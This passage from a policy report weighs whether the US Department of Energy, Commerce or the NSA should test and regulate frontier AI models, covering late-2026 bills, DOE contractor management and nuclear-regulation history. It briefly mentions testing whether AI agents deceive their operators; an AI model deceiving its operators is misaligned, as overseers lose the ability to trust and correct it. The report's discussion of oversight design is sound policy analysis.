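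In August, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and four other Democrats asked the administration which agencies and officials decided whether a model could be released or exported, because they could not tell who was in charge. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026) lists the agencies whose roles they wanted explained, including the Commerce Department and its AI center, the NSA and CISA.

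The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The federation wants independent assessors from federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. Sixteen of the Department's 17 laboratories have this status, but the proposal's examples, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the Defense Department. The federation favors these centers because they already work with the agencies the order puts in charge, have secure facilities, and take no money from the developers they would assess. The Department's laboratories could match the secure facilities, but their many partnerships with AI companies make it harder for them to claim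 the same financial independence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the group, which reports to the President and his chief of staff. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) also names Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor among its leaders.

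None of the four comes from the Department of Energy, so the Department does not have a leading seat. It might still be a member, but no public source seems to list the full membership.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the President's outside science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Nuclear weapons are not listed separately, although they could come up under dual-use applications.

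In early December the group gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline. The laboratories could in principle supply expertise to the auditors, but the developers will hire the auditors.

### The Commerce bills of late 2026

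By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test or assess models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
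| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would let Commerce stop a model because it is dangerous, a power S. 2938 would not give the Department of Energy. The comparison lists no role for the Department of Energy in any of the three, but it is short and could omit a minor one.

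The original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an under secretary of commerce license private organizations to assess the largest developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a nuclear weapon, if that help is not publicly available. A private assessor without security clearances could check whether a model's answer was already published, but someone from NNSA or its laboratories would probably have to judge whether an unpublished answer was correct. The bill also provides for expert panels on particular risks to advise on licensing, and weapons scientists could serve on them.

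The July version also set a lower penalty than Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer would pay up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas S. 2938 makes $1 million a day the minimum.

The SAFE AI Act would need the most government staff because federal evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The Commerce center now has far too few people for that. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, giving the center some time to hire staff or borrow experts from the laboratories.

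OpenAI also prefers Commerce, and in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* it proposes strengthening the Commerce center as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. This preference is weak evidence that Commerce would be the better regulator, because companies may like an agency that has so far worked through voluntary agreements. But it does suggest that the center would get companies' cooperation more easily.

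### The Department as nuclear tester

Before sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed a narrower role for the Department in the summer of 2026. Their ATOMIC Act would have the national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks before public release. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill would apply to developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in the previous five years or had used a very large amount of computing to train a model.

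The testers would check whether models help users make or acquire a nuclear weapon, reveal Restricted Data, or pose risks to the control of weapons and nuclear sites. They would then plan how to deal with any dangers they found. Unlike S. 2938, the bill would protect companies' trade secrets. An aide to Maloy said the aim was to learn what models could do and that the bill was "not putting guardrails" on them, so the Department would again test models without the power to make decisions about them.

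The Maloy and Jacobs bills put nuclear testing in the Department of Energy and general regulation in Commerce, much as the two departments divided the work in their 2024 agreement. The bills could work together, because Commerce officials with the right clearances could use the laboratories' results when deciding whether to block a release.

### Cantwell's framework and the November proposal

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7, 2026, in which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing for help with nuclear or biological weapons might require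 national security expertise, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. The national security testing could involve the Department's weapons laboratories, though the aide did not name them. Cantwell chose NIST even though the Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is in her home state of Washington.

Committee jurisdiction may explain part of this pattern. The Department of Energy AI Act came from two members of the Senate energy committee, which oversees the Department. The Senate sent both the 2024 bill on a Commerce review office and S. 2938 to the commerce committee, which oversees NIST and has an interest in enlarging it. Democrats take over Congress in January, so Cantwell will probably chair the commerce committee, and a bill that gives the lead to the Department of Energy may be harder to advance there.

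*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November, would have the laboratories help write the standards, a larger role than supplying tests. They would work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to define a scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.

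The proposal bases its scale partly on the Department's three hazard categories for its own nuclear facilities. The categories depend on whether an accident could do serious harm beyond the site, elsewhere on the site, or only close to the building. For most facilities, staff can determine the category from the amount of radioactive material inside. No similarly reliable measurement exists for AI, so the agencies would have to assign levels by testing. The Department could contribute its experience of matching safeguards to hazards, but it would have to develop most of the measurements with others.

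Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check the safeguards as developers built their models. The proposal compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants, but does not specify which agency would employ them. Inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the Department of Energy.

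## Contractor-run laboratories and the Department's management record

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, like most arguments for making the Department the lead, assumes that the Department would run an AI program well. The Department has finished some very difficult projects and wasted billions of dollars on others. How much those failures matter for an AI program depends on the kind of work involved and on who would do it, since contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories.

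### How the contracts work

Outside organizations run the laboratories under management and operating contracts, which date from the Manhattan Project. According to DOE (2025), the Department's guide to these contracts, Congress kept the arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 because it wanted private industry's skills even while the government had a monopoly on nuclear material. Other agencies may use these contracts if they have the legal authority, but so far only the Department does. It has 29, down from about 52.

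The contractor that runs a laboratory is generally a company that its parent organizations created for that one site. It can work for others only where the contract allows. Its budget is usually a separate line in the Department's budget, and the Treasury covers its checks overnight. In 1982 the Supreme Court called these agreements "a unique species of contract" because the contractors have a lot of independence but still take general direction from the government.

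Universities, research nonprofits and engineering companies bid for the contracts, often together, but competition can be rare. Stanford has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962, and the nonprofit Battelle has run Pacific Northwest since 1965. When the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* last listed the office's ten laboratories, the Department had never put either contract out to competition. Six of the other eight contracts ran for five years, and the contractor could earn up to 15 more through good performance.

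The Department pays the contractor's costs and usually adds a fee. A laboratory's fee can be at most 75 percent of what the same formula would give a factory operator, and the Department can choose to pay no fee. Officials grade the contractor every year, and the grades determine how much of the fee it earns. At the Office of Science, according to DOE (2014), the science programs and the local federal office check each laboratory against a list of "notable outcomes" and read outside reviews. They then meet to make the grades consistent across all ten laboratories.

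The manager of the local federal office, called a site office, is accountable for the contract and for overseeing the laboratory's daily activities, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management System*. In principle, the federal government sets the laboratory's goals and the contractor decides how to meet them.

Poneman's 2024 figures of 95,000 contractors and 14,000 federal officials gave a ratio of about seven to one. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reported that more than 3,500 of the Department's 15,705 federal employees left during 2025, which would leave about 12,200. With the contracts guide's figure of about 100,000 contractor staff, the ratio is now roughly eight to one, unless the Department has refilled many of the jobs since the federal hiring freeze ended in October 2025.

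### Decisions that contractors cannot make

Federal rules bar the contractors' employees from supervising government staff or deciding basic government policy. The Department's offices disagree about which decisions contractors may make. In March 2025 Secretary Wright ordered changes to move decisions closer to the laboratories. The Office of Science then let laboratory directors, who work for contractors, approve the main stages of 20 construction projects. NNSA's lawyers advised that giving such approvals was an inherently governmental function, so NNSA kept that authority with federal officials, according to a July 2026 GAO report.

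The same reasoning would surely apply to deciding whether a company may release an AI model. If Livermore's testers found in a week that a new model gave dangerous advice, they would have to pass the finding to a federal official who knew enough to judge it, but most of the 12,200 federal staff work on weapons, cleanup or energy.

### Construction

The Department's management of its contractors has been on GAO's list of federal programs at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement since 1990. In 2009 GAO narrowed the entry to NNSA and the cleanup program. The latest edition, GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), rates NNSA as fully meeting one of the five conditions for leaving the list, leadership commitment, and partially meeting the other four: capacity, a plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The cleanup program met three, and GAO thought it might eventually come off the list.

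The largest failures are buildings. In this table, the first figures come from the plan of the year shown.

| Project | Earlier plan | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, Y-12 | 2018: $6.5 billion, operating by 2026 | $10.35 billion, fully operating in 2034 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, Savannah River | 2007: $4.8 billion, operating in 2016 | $17.2 billion, finished in 2048; cancelled in 2018 |
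| Plutonium pit plant, Savannah River | 2021: up to $10.65 billion | Up to $25 billion |

NNSA began planning the Uranium Processing Facility in 2004 to replace old buildings that process uranium for weapons and naval reactors. In 2012 the project's managers found that the equipment would not fit in the building as designed. They had to raise the roof by about 13 feet, which added more than $500 million to the cost. NNSA later investigated the project's more recent cost growth and concluded that it had learned of the problem late partly because of poor contractor oversight and unreliable data. Until the new plant is ready, workers will keep using a 1945 building that, GAO notes, is older than modern safety codes.

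The mixed-oxide plant was supposed to turn 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel under an agreement with Russia. The Department spent more than $5 billion on it before canceling it. The builder disputed the $17.2 billion estimate and said it could finish the plant for much less, but its own figure was still far above the 2007 plan. The government also paid South Carolina $600 million in 2020 to settle a dispute over plutonium it had left in the state.

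NNSA now plans to use the unfinished building to make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. NNSA is supposed to produce 80 a year, 50 at Savannah River and 30 at Los Alamos. Los Alamos completed the first pit for a new warhead in October 2024, but NNSA has said that it cannot meet the legal requirement of 80 a year by 2030. A federal court ruled in 2024 that NNSA had failed to do a proper environmental review, which it now expects to finish by March 2027. According to GAO, as of April 2026 NNSA still had no full cost estimate for restoring pit production that met GAO's standards.

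GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that total cost overruns on NNSA's major projects under way had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and that their combined delays had grown from 9 years to 30. Two buildings of the uranium plant accounted for about 80 percent of the extra cost, but seven other projects had exceeded their budgets by more than 20 percent or were expected to. The $4.8 billion is 480 times the Commerce center's present annual funding.

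Project size seems to matter a lot to whether the Department controls costs. Most of the small construction projects that NNSA funded from 2019 to 2023 met their cost targets or were on course to. An AI testing program would need some secure rooms and a modest number of computers, so those projects are a better guide to its likely cost than a uranium plant is.

### Research

The Exascale Computing Project is probably the Department's best recent example of a large computing program. The Department spent $1.8 billion over seven years to write software that could use the supercomputers it was about to buy. Six of the laboratories led the work, and about a thousand researchers took part. Managers set measurable goals, such as making a group of scientific programs run at least 50 times faster than on older machines. The project met its main goals and finished largely on schedule.

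Buying the computers went less smoothly. In 2015 the Department ordered Aurora for delivery to Argonne in 2018. Intel then dropped the chip it had planned to use, and the Department changed the order to a much faster machine due in 2021. Aurora did not pass an exaflop until 2024. The delay was mostly Intel's fault, but the Department would also depend on suppliers in an AI program.

GAO removed the Office of Science from its high-risk list in 2009 because the office had become better at managing projects. GAO had credited part of this success to frequent reviews by experts from outside each project team, who caught problems early. Wright's 2025 changes would end the requirement for many of these reviews on projects costing up to $300 million. Such projects make up about half of the active large projects at the laboratories and weapons sites. Officials expect the changes to save time and money,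 but when GAO asked how they would tell whether the changes had worked, neither the Office of Science nor NNSA had set specific goals.

Stockpile stewardship, the program for keeping nuclear weapons reliable without exploding them, is a success of another kind. Since the last American nuclear test, in September 1992, the weapons laboratories have used simulations, experiments and inspections of old warheads. Each year the directors of the three laboratories write to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, giving their own judgment of whether the weapons still work and whether a test is needed. The Secretaries must forward the letters to the President unchanged. Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's warheads, so a second group of designers looks for mistakes the first missed.

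No president has had to order a nuclear test. This is limited evidence that the letters were right, because nobody has exploded a warhead to check. The program has also had expensive trouble with its facilities. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a giant laser for studying fusion, opened in 2009, years late and far over budget. In December 2022, about ten years after the target date, a fusion experiment there first produced more energy than the laser had put in.

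### Oversight

The Department has a poorer record in checking other people's work than in research. It has had trouble judging its contractors, and sometimes its own part in their failures. According to GAO, the cleanup office's review of problems at a nuclear waste site in New Mexico did not acknowledge that the office had hired an inexperienced contractor and had failed to make sure the company had enough support.

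A $90 million NNSA software system for collecting and analyzing safety data is a case closer to AI. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that NNSA had not developed measures of the project's success or standards for deciding whether the software met its users' needs. An agency that tests AI models has to decide in advance what counts as a pass, and NNSA failed to do that for software it had ordered.

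The Department has also vetted companies' products. It ran the Energy Star label for energy-efficient appliances with the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2010 GAO investigators applied for the label for 20 fictitious products and got approval for 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The agencies had been accepting manufacturers' own claims, and afterward they required tests by independent laboratories. Any AI program that relied on developers' own test results would have the same weakness.

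### The complaint that the Department micromanages

Critics have accused the Department of supervising its laboratories too closely as well as too loosely. In 2014 a panel set up by Congress and led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, concluded that the reform that created NNSA had failed. It found that too many headquarters offices could give orders or block work without being responsible for the result. Trust between the government and the contractors had broken down, and federal staff spent their time checking individual transactions. The panel recommended restoring the Secretary's clear authority over the weapons program. It also recommended replacing most performance fees with fixed ones, because the yearly contest over fees had distracted both sides.

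In 2015 a commission that reviewed all 17 laboratories, led by Jared Cohon and T.J. Glauthier, reached similar conclusions. It counted more than 50 earlier reviews in four decades, many with the same findings. The commissioners thought the Department should decide what the laboratories worked on, leave them free to decide how, and then hold them responsible for the results. They found that the Office of Science came closest to working this way and recommended its methods to the other offices.

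The two kinds of criticism are compatible. A site office can demand hundreds of reports and still not notice that a building is too small for its equipment, because checking paperwork is different from understanding the work. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the Department was cutting outdated and duplicate operating rules, citing more than three decades of such recommendations. This should help the laboratories work faster. But if the Department loses a fifth of its federal staff at the same time, it may have too few people to catch serious mistakes.

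### Which cases resemble testing AI models

Testing an AI model has little in common with building a uranium plant. It requires no concrete, special ventilation or environmental review, and a failed test causes a delay of days rather than years. The Department's construction overruns are therefore a poor basis for predicting the quality of its AI testing. The overruns would be much more relevant if the government wanted the Department to build its own very large data centers, or new protected sites for companies' training runs.

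Among the successes, the yearly weapons assessment most resembles AI testing. In both, experts must judge something dangerous that they cannot fully test and send their doubts in writing to someone who may not want to hear them. A law on AI testing could directly copy the assessment's use of a second laboratory to check the first one's work and its rule that nobody may edit the testers' findings before the decision maker reads them.

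The laboratories' warhead work is a poor match for the pace of AI testing. The weapons laboratories assess a few slowly changing warhead types every year, whereas Executive Order 14409 allows the government at most 30 days with a new AI model. NNSA's year of testing Anthropic's models does not show how it would handle that deadline, because no release was being held for the results.

Most of the work in running a compulsory program is oversight, which includes scheduling tests, writing fair rules, keeping rival companies' secrets separate, dealing with their lawyers and deciding what a bad result means. Federal staff would do most of this, and their oversight is where the Department has been weakest. The record therefore gives good reason to trust the laboratories as testers, but much less reason to trust the Department's headquarters to manage the whole system.

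An AI program would also compete for managers' attention. GAO puts the cost of NNSA's ongoing nuclear modernization at $200 billion and describes the agency as the busiest it has been since the Cold War. If NNSA spent $50 million a year on AI testing, five times the Commerce center's funding, that would be about 0.2 percent of its budget. An Energy Secretary dealing with a troubled pit plant might give it little attention. A center of the same size would also be minor at Commerce, but it would not have to compete with weapons programs.

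### Commerce and the NSA

None of the 38 areas on GAO's 2025 High-Risk List is specific to Commerce, though the list included Commerce's weather satellites until 2019 and its 2020 census until 2023. The satellite problems are fairly comparable to the Department of Energy's construction troubles. Commerce, the Defense Department and NASA shared a satellite program whose expected cost more than doubled, from about $6.5 billion, before the White House broke it up in 2010.

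Commerce has more experience than the Department of Energy in testing companies' technology. NIST runs a program with the Canadian government that checks encryption products before federal agencies may use them. Private laboratories test the products, and government staff review the results. The program has worked for 30 years and gives buyers a common standard. But companies have often waited more than a year for an answer because the government has too few reviewers, and a frontier AI developer would find that wait intolerable. The Commerce center already tests leading developers' models before release, but the quality of its tests is hard to judge now that it has stopped publishing its research.

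The NSA is harder still to assess, because most of its work on the cyber framework is secret. Its best-known management failure is Trailblazer, a program for analyzing intercepted communications that it abandoned in about 2006 after spending more than $1 billion. Its parent, the Defense Department, has five areas of its own on GAO's list, and GAO calls it the only major agency that has never received a clean opinion on its accounts. Nobody cites these problems as a reason to keep the NSA from testing models for hacking ability. By the same standard, the Department of Energy's place on the list is more a reason to design an AI program carefully than to rule the Department out.

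### Accountability and hiring

The main objection to using contractors is that they make it hard to tell who is responsible. If a laboratory failed to detect a dangerous capability in a model, the Secretary could blame the contractor, and the contractor could reply that the federal office had approved its test plan. The contractor's worst financial penalty would normally be the loss of its fee, which is small compared with the harm a bad decision about a model could do.

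The Department can punish a contractor, but slowly. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, shutting the site for almost three years. The laboratory had packed the drum with the wrong kind of absorbent, an organic cat litter. NNSA cut the laboratory contractor's fee for that year by about 90 percent and later opened the contract to competition. A new contractor, Triad, took over in November 2018, more than four years after the accident. The University of California, which was part of the old contractor, is also part of Triad, and most of the staff kept their jobs.

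Supporters reply that contractors can hire faster than the government and pay more, and the evidence for this is fairly good. GAO found in 2025 that NNSA's contractors had generally met their staffing plans in recent years, while NNSA's own federal workforce remained too small. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 did not apply directly to the laboratories. Federal shortages are severe in the Department's cleanup office, which had 19 nuclear engineers and 23 vacancies for them at the end of fiscal 2025, according to GAO.

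The Department could also start AI testing without a new competition by assigning the work to a laboratory under its existing contract. Awarding a new contract can take years. In 2022, after rival bidders had protested, NNSA cancelled an award worth up to $28 billion to run Pantex and Y-12 and had to start again.

But other agencies can also use the laboratories' staff through a standing program, and Homeland Security has special access to the laboratories by law. Commerce can also hire through its own contractor, since NIST already pays the nonprofit MITRE to run a cybersecurity research center. So the hiring advantage applies to contractors in general, not only to the Department's laboratories.

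Neither department could hand the final decisions to a contractor, so both would need capable federal officials, though they might not need many. If developers released 30 frontier models a year, and four officials spent three weeks on the test results for each, the work would take 360 weeks of staff time a year, or about eight full-time employees. Finding eight people who understand frontier models and will accept a federal salary would probably be harder for either department than finding the money to pay them.

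## Promoting a technology and policing it in one department

Even a well-run agency may be a poor judge of a technology it wants to succeed. The argument for making the Department the lead on frontier AI depends on the assumption that it would judge the models impartially.

1. An agency that has to advance a technology tends to play down its dangers.
2. The Department has to advance AI, and it depends on the companies whose models it would judge.
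3. Therefore the Department should not be the judge.

An agency has a conflict of missions when it has two jobs and doing one well makes the other harder. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Capture is a different problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, perhaps because its staff hope to work for them one day. Splitting an agency in two can end a conflict of missions, but companies can still capture the new regulator.

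### The Atomic Energy Commission

The main evidence for the objection comes from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department's predecessor, which had to promote private nuclear power and regulate it while continuing to make weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

The Commission's early trouble was more a conflict of missions than capture by the industry. In the mid-1950s utilities were wary of the costs and risks of reactors, while the government was in a hurry because it feared that the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. The Commission was trying to persuade companies to build reactors, and it worried that strict rules would put them off.

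In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary reactors, and the Commission's outside safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to say it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. One of the majority explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". The Commission also refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some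 of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

After the dispute, staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission considered splitting it but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress instead made the Commission publish its advisers' reports and hold public hearings on reactors. Supporters of the Department make much the same argument about recruiting for AI today.

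These reforms did not prevent a more serious failure. Reactors had emergency systems to pump in water if a pipe broke and the core lost its coolant. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Commission's Idaho test site tested this kind of system on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only a warning. But the Commission was asking President Nixon to support breeder reactors at the time, and it had already moved money to them from safety research. It tried to keep the result from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. When the news got out, the Commission had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days. The hearings led to small but important changes in the cooling rules and further damaged the Commission's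 reputation.

Walker thinks officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. He also credits the Commission's regulators with imposing high standards over the industry's protests. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff might be expected to criticize its predecessor, so his praise is fairly convincing. He describes his account of events after 1971 as tentative.

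Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Congress did not split the Commission until the energy crisis, when Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably to license them faster. In an October 1974 memorandum, the White House budget office told President Ford that the bill would combine scattered energy research programs and separate promotion from safety, "a reform long sought by many groups" (*Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510*, 1974). Congress declared in *Public Law 93-438* (1974) that separating the regulators was in the public interest. The new regulator started with about $140 million a year, while the research agency that became part of the Department had $4.2 billion, 30 times as much.

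Separating promotion from regulation did not guarantee good regulation. In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about leaks and corrosion at reactors but had not connected them, and it had considered Davis-Besse the best performer in its region.

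### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint program of the Department and the Navy, is the best counterexample to the objection. It designs the reactors for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It also sets and enforces its own safety rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no authority over it.

In 1989 a congressman asked GAO to investigate claims that the program's laboratories and training reactors were unsafe. GAO (1991) wrote to more than 4,000 workers asking them to report problems, took its own air samples and reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports. It found no basis for the claims, and no accident at the training reactors had ever damaged the fuel. The program's field offices had carried out 919 formal audits in three years, more than one every working day. The program's records for one month at the Idaho site listed 199 radiation-control faults, nearly all minor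 and all listed as corrected. GAO thought, though, that the program's secrecy had made the public suspicious.

*Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) helps explain this record. About 80 percent of the headquarters staff at Naval Reactors were scientists and engineers. Its director served for eight years, while most senior leaders at the Department's headquarters stayed about two. Its program managers could not trade safety for output, and staff passed bad news up quickly. The program also asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review its designs, although it did not have to.

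Naval Reactors shows that one organization can promote a technology and police it safely. But it polices reactors that the government owns and sailors live beside, and an accident would badly damage the program itself. It does not have to judge rival companies' products or decide whether to delay a partner's sales. Its success is good evidence that the Department could run its own AI systems safely if it hired and kept the right people, but much weaker evidence about how the Department would treat OpenAI or Google.

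### The board that can only recommend

In the rest of the nuclear weapons complex, the Department judged its own safety without those advantages. In 1988 GAO wrote that the Department "for the most part regulates itself" on nuclear safety. GAO had been asking for outside reviews since 1981, because the Department's own field offices approved most of the documents meant to show that its facilities were safe.

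That year Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent panel of five experts who advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at about 100 nuclear facilities. The board's recommendations are public, and the Secretary must answer them publicly. But the board cannot fine the Department or shut down a facility.

This can work when the Department cooperates, and for most of three decades it did. But Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the board's staff had complained that year that a new Department policy was keeping information from them, including material about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. Congress later had the two agencies put their terms of access in writing. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported that the Department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months.

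A year later the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight explicit denials of access and called its access problems the worst in its history. The Department had shut the board's staff out of safety calls and withheld schedules for some high-hazard experiments. The board had to abandon a review of the testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray electricity. The Department was also rewriting its nuclear safety rules without showing the board many of the drafts. It said the information it withheld was internal, not yet final, or about facilities outside the board's remit. The law requires the Department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access". The Secretary had not answered the board's April letter, and Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November.

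The board also lost its quorum in January 2025, when its former chair retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). By the summer of 2026 it had one member, and President Trump had announced no nominees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The Spokesman-Review cited a GAO finding that after a year without a quorum the board could not issue formal recommendations. A president can therefore weaken an outside board just by leaving its seats empty.

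The board's staff still find problems. In June 2026 a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, caught fire at Los Alamos. The board counted it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and most of the building's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). The outside board had evidently noticed the pattern but been unable to stop it.

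### Whether the Department could judge AI companies

The objection's second premise is true. The Genesis Mission gives the Department the job of using AI to speed up research, and the Department shares projects, machines and land with AI companies. If Livermore's testers found that a partner's new model gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, acting on the finding might delay a tool that thousands of laboratory scientists were waiting for and damage a partnership that the Secretary had personally announced.

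There is no public evidence that the Department has softened a test result. When it tests AI models for nuclear risks, its incentives probably favor caution, because NNSA is responsible for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and would share the blame if a chatbot taught someone to build one. Laboratory staff also gain work and money when people take AI's dangers seriously, so they might exaggerate them. The conflict of interest would be greater in tests for cyberattacks or loss of control, where the Department has no comparable duty to offset its interest in using the models.

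The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is also imperfect. The Commission feared that strict rules would drive away a reluctant industry, but AI companies are spending enormous sums without the Department's encouragement. However, fear of a foreign rival pushed the Commission to hurry, and fear of China could hurry any agency judging AI.

The other candidates have conflicts too. Commerce's main job is to promote American business, and its AI center is the industry's point of contact with the government. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may value the hacking skills it is supposed to treat as a danger. The objection is therefore a better argument for a new independent agency than for Commerce or the NSA, but that agency would have to be built almost from nothing.

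### Possible remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is a separate testing office inside the Department, with its own budget and a director who serves a long fixed term, as at Naval Reactors. Genesis Mission staff would have no say over its results. Matthews and colleagues proposed something similar for nuclear safety in 2004. The office would need its own AI specialists, who are scarce, and it would still answer to a Secretary who also wants the Genesis Mission to succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission had a separate regulatory staff, but the commissioners who promoted nuclear power also made the final regulatory decisions and could move money away from safety research.

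An outside board would be more independent. Congress gave the nuclear safety board $42 million for fiscal 2026, more than four times the Commerce center's funding, and the board still could not get documents it was legally entitled to see. An AI board would need a way to enforce its access, such as a right to go to court, and a rule that kept it working when seats were empty. It would also need good managers, since GAO reports that reviews in 2018 found a dysfunctional culture at the nuclear board. Members would need clearances to read the nuclear results, and a 30-day test does not leave time for added layers of review.

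The Department could also test models but make no rules, leaving a different agency to decide what to do about the results. This arrangement probably fits the history best. In the Idaho cooling experiments, the researchers found the problem, and the Commission's headquarters tried to keep it quiet. If the law had required the researchers to send their results to an independent regulator on the same day, the Commission could not have hidden them. As with other arrangements that borrow the laboratories, there could be delays, and the regulator would need its own experts. The Department could also influence the results by choosing which tests to run, so the regulator should choose the tests or at least approve the list.

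None of these remedies prevents capture. A tester at any agency may hope for a job at an AI company that pays several times as much. The usual safeguard is to bar testers from joining a company soon after judging its product, but this makes testers even harder to hire.

### Claims about the Department's culture

People also argue that the Department has the wrong culture for this work, partly because its scientists are too open. The 1999 security report gave some support to this, and a scientist who likes to publish may be careless with a company's secrets. But openness can also bring out bad news. In 1969 the Livermore scientists John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin said publicly that the radiation limits of the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded their laboratory, could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most radiation experts thought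 they had greatly exaggerated the risk. The Commission nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut the permitted releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about a hundred, partly to reassure the public. This willingness to contradict a funder is valuable in a tester who can also protect a company's weights. It matters less for a regulator, whose federal staff would mostly not be laboratory scientists.

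Slow approval is mainly a problem for a regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission took about a year to process a reactor construction permit in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970. Its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent in that time, but its regulatory staff grew by only 50 percent, so understaffing explains much of the delay. Approval remained slow after the split. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, describe five decades of attempts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They find that the latest reforms are making it more efficient but warn against weakening its independence, which they think helped nuclear power to grow. There is little evidence that the Department would be especially slow to approve AI models, because it has rarely had to approve companies' products.

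The evidence for a compliance habit, in which staff follow rules without asking whether the work is safe, is better but mixed. Matthews and colleagues, writing for the nuclear safety board, describe a pendulum swing at the weapons sites. Early in the Cold War the sites relied on experts and had few rules, so they produced a great deal and took serious risks. In the late 1980s, teams of auditors arrived with detailed regulations that kept changing, and output collapsed. Risks fell, partly because the sites were doing less work. A later system tried to fit the safety rules to each job, with some success.

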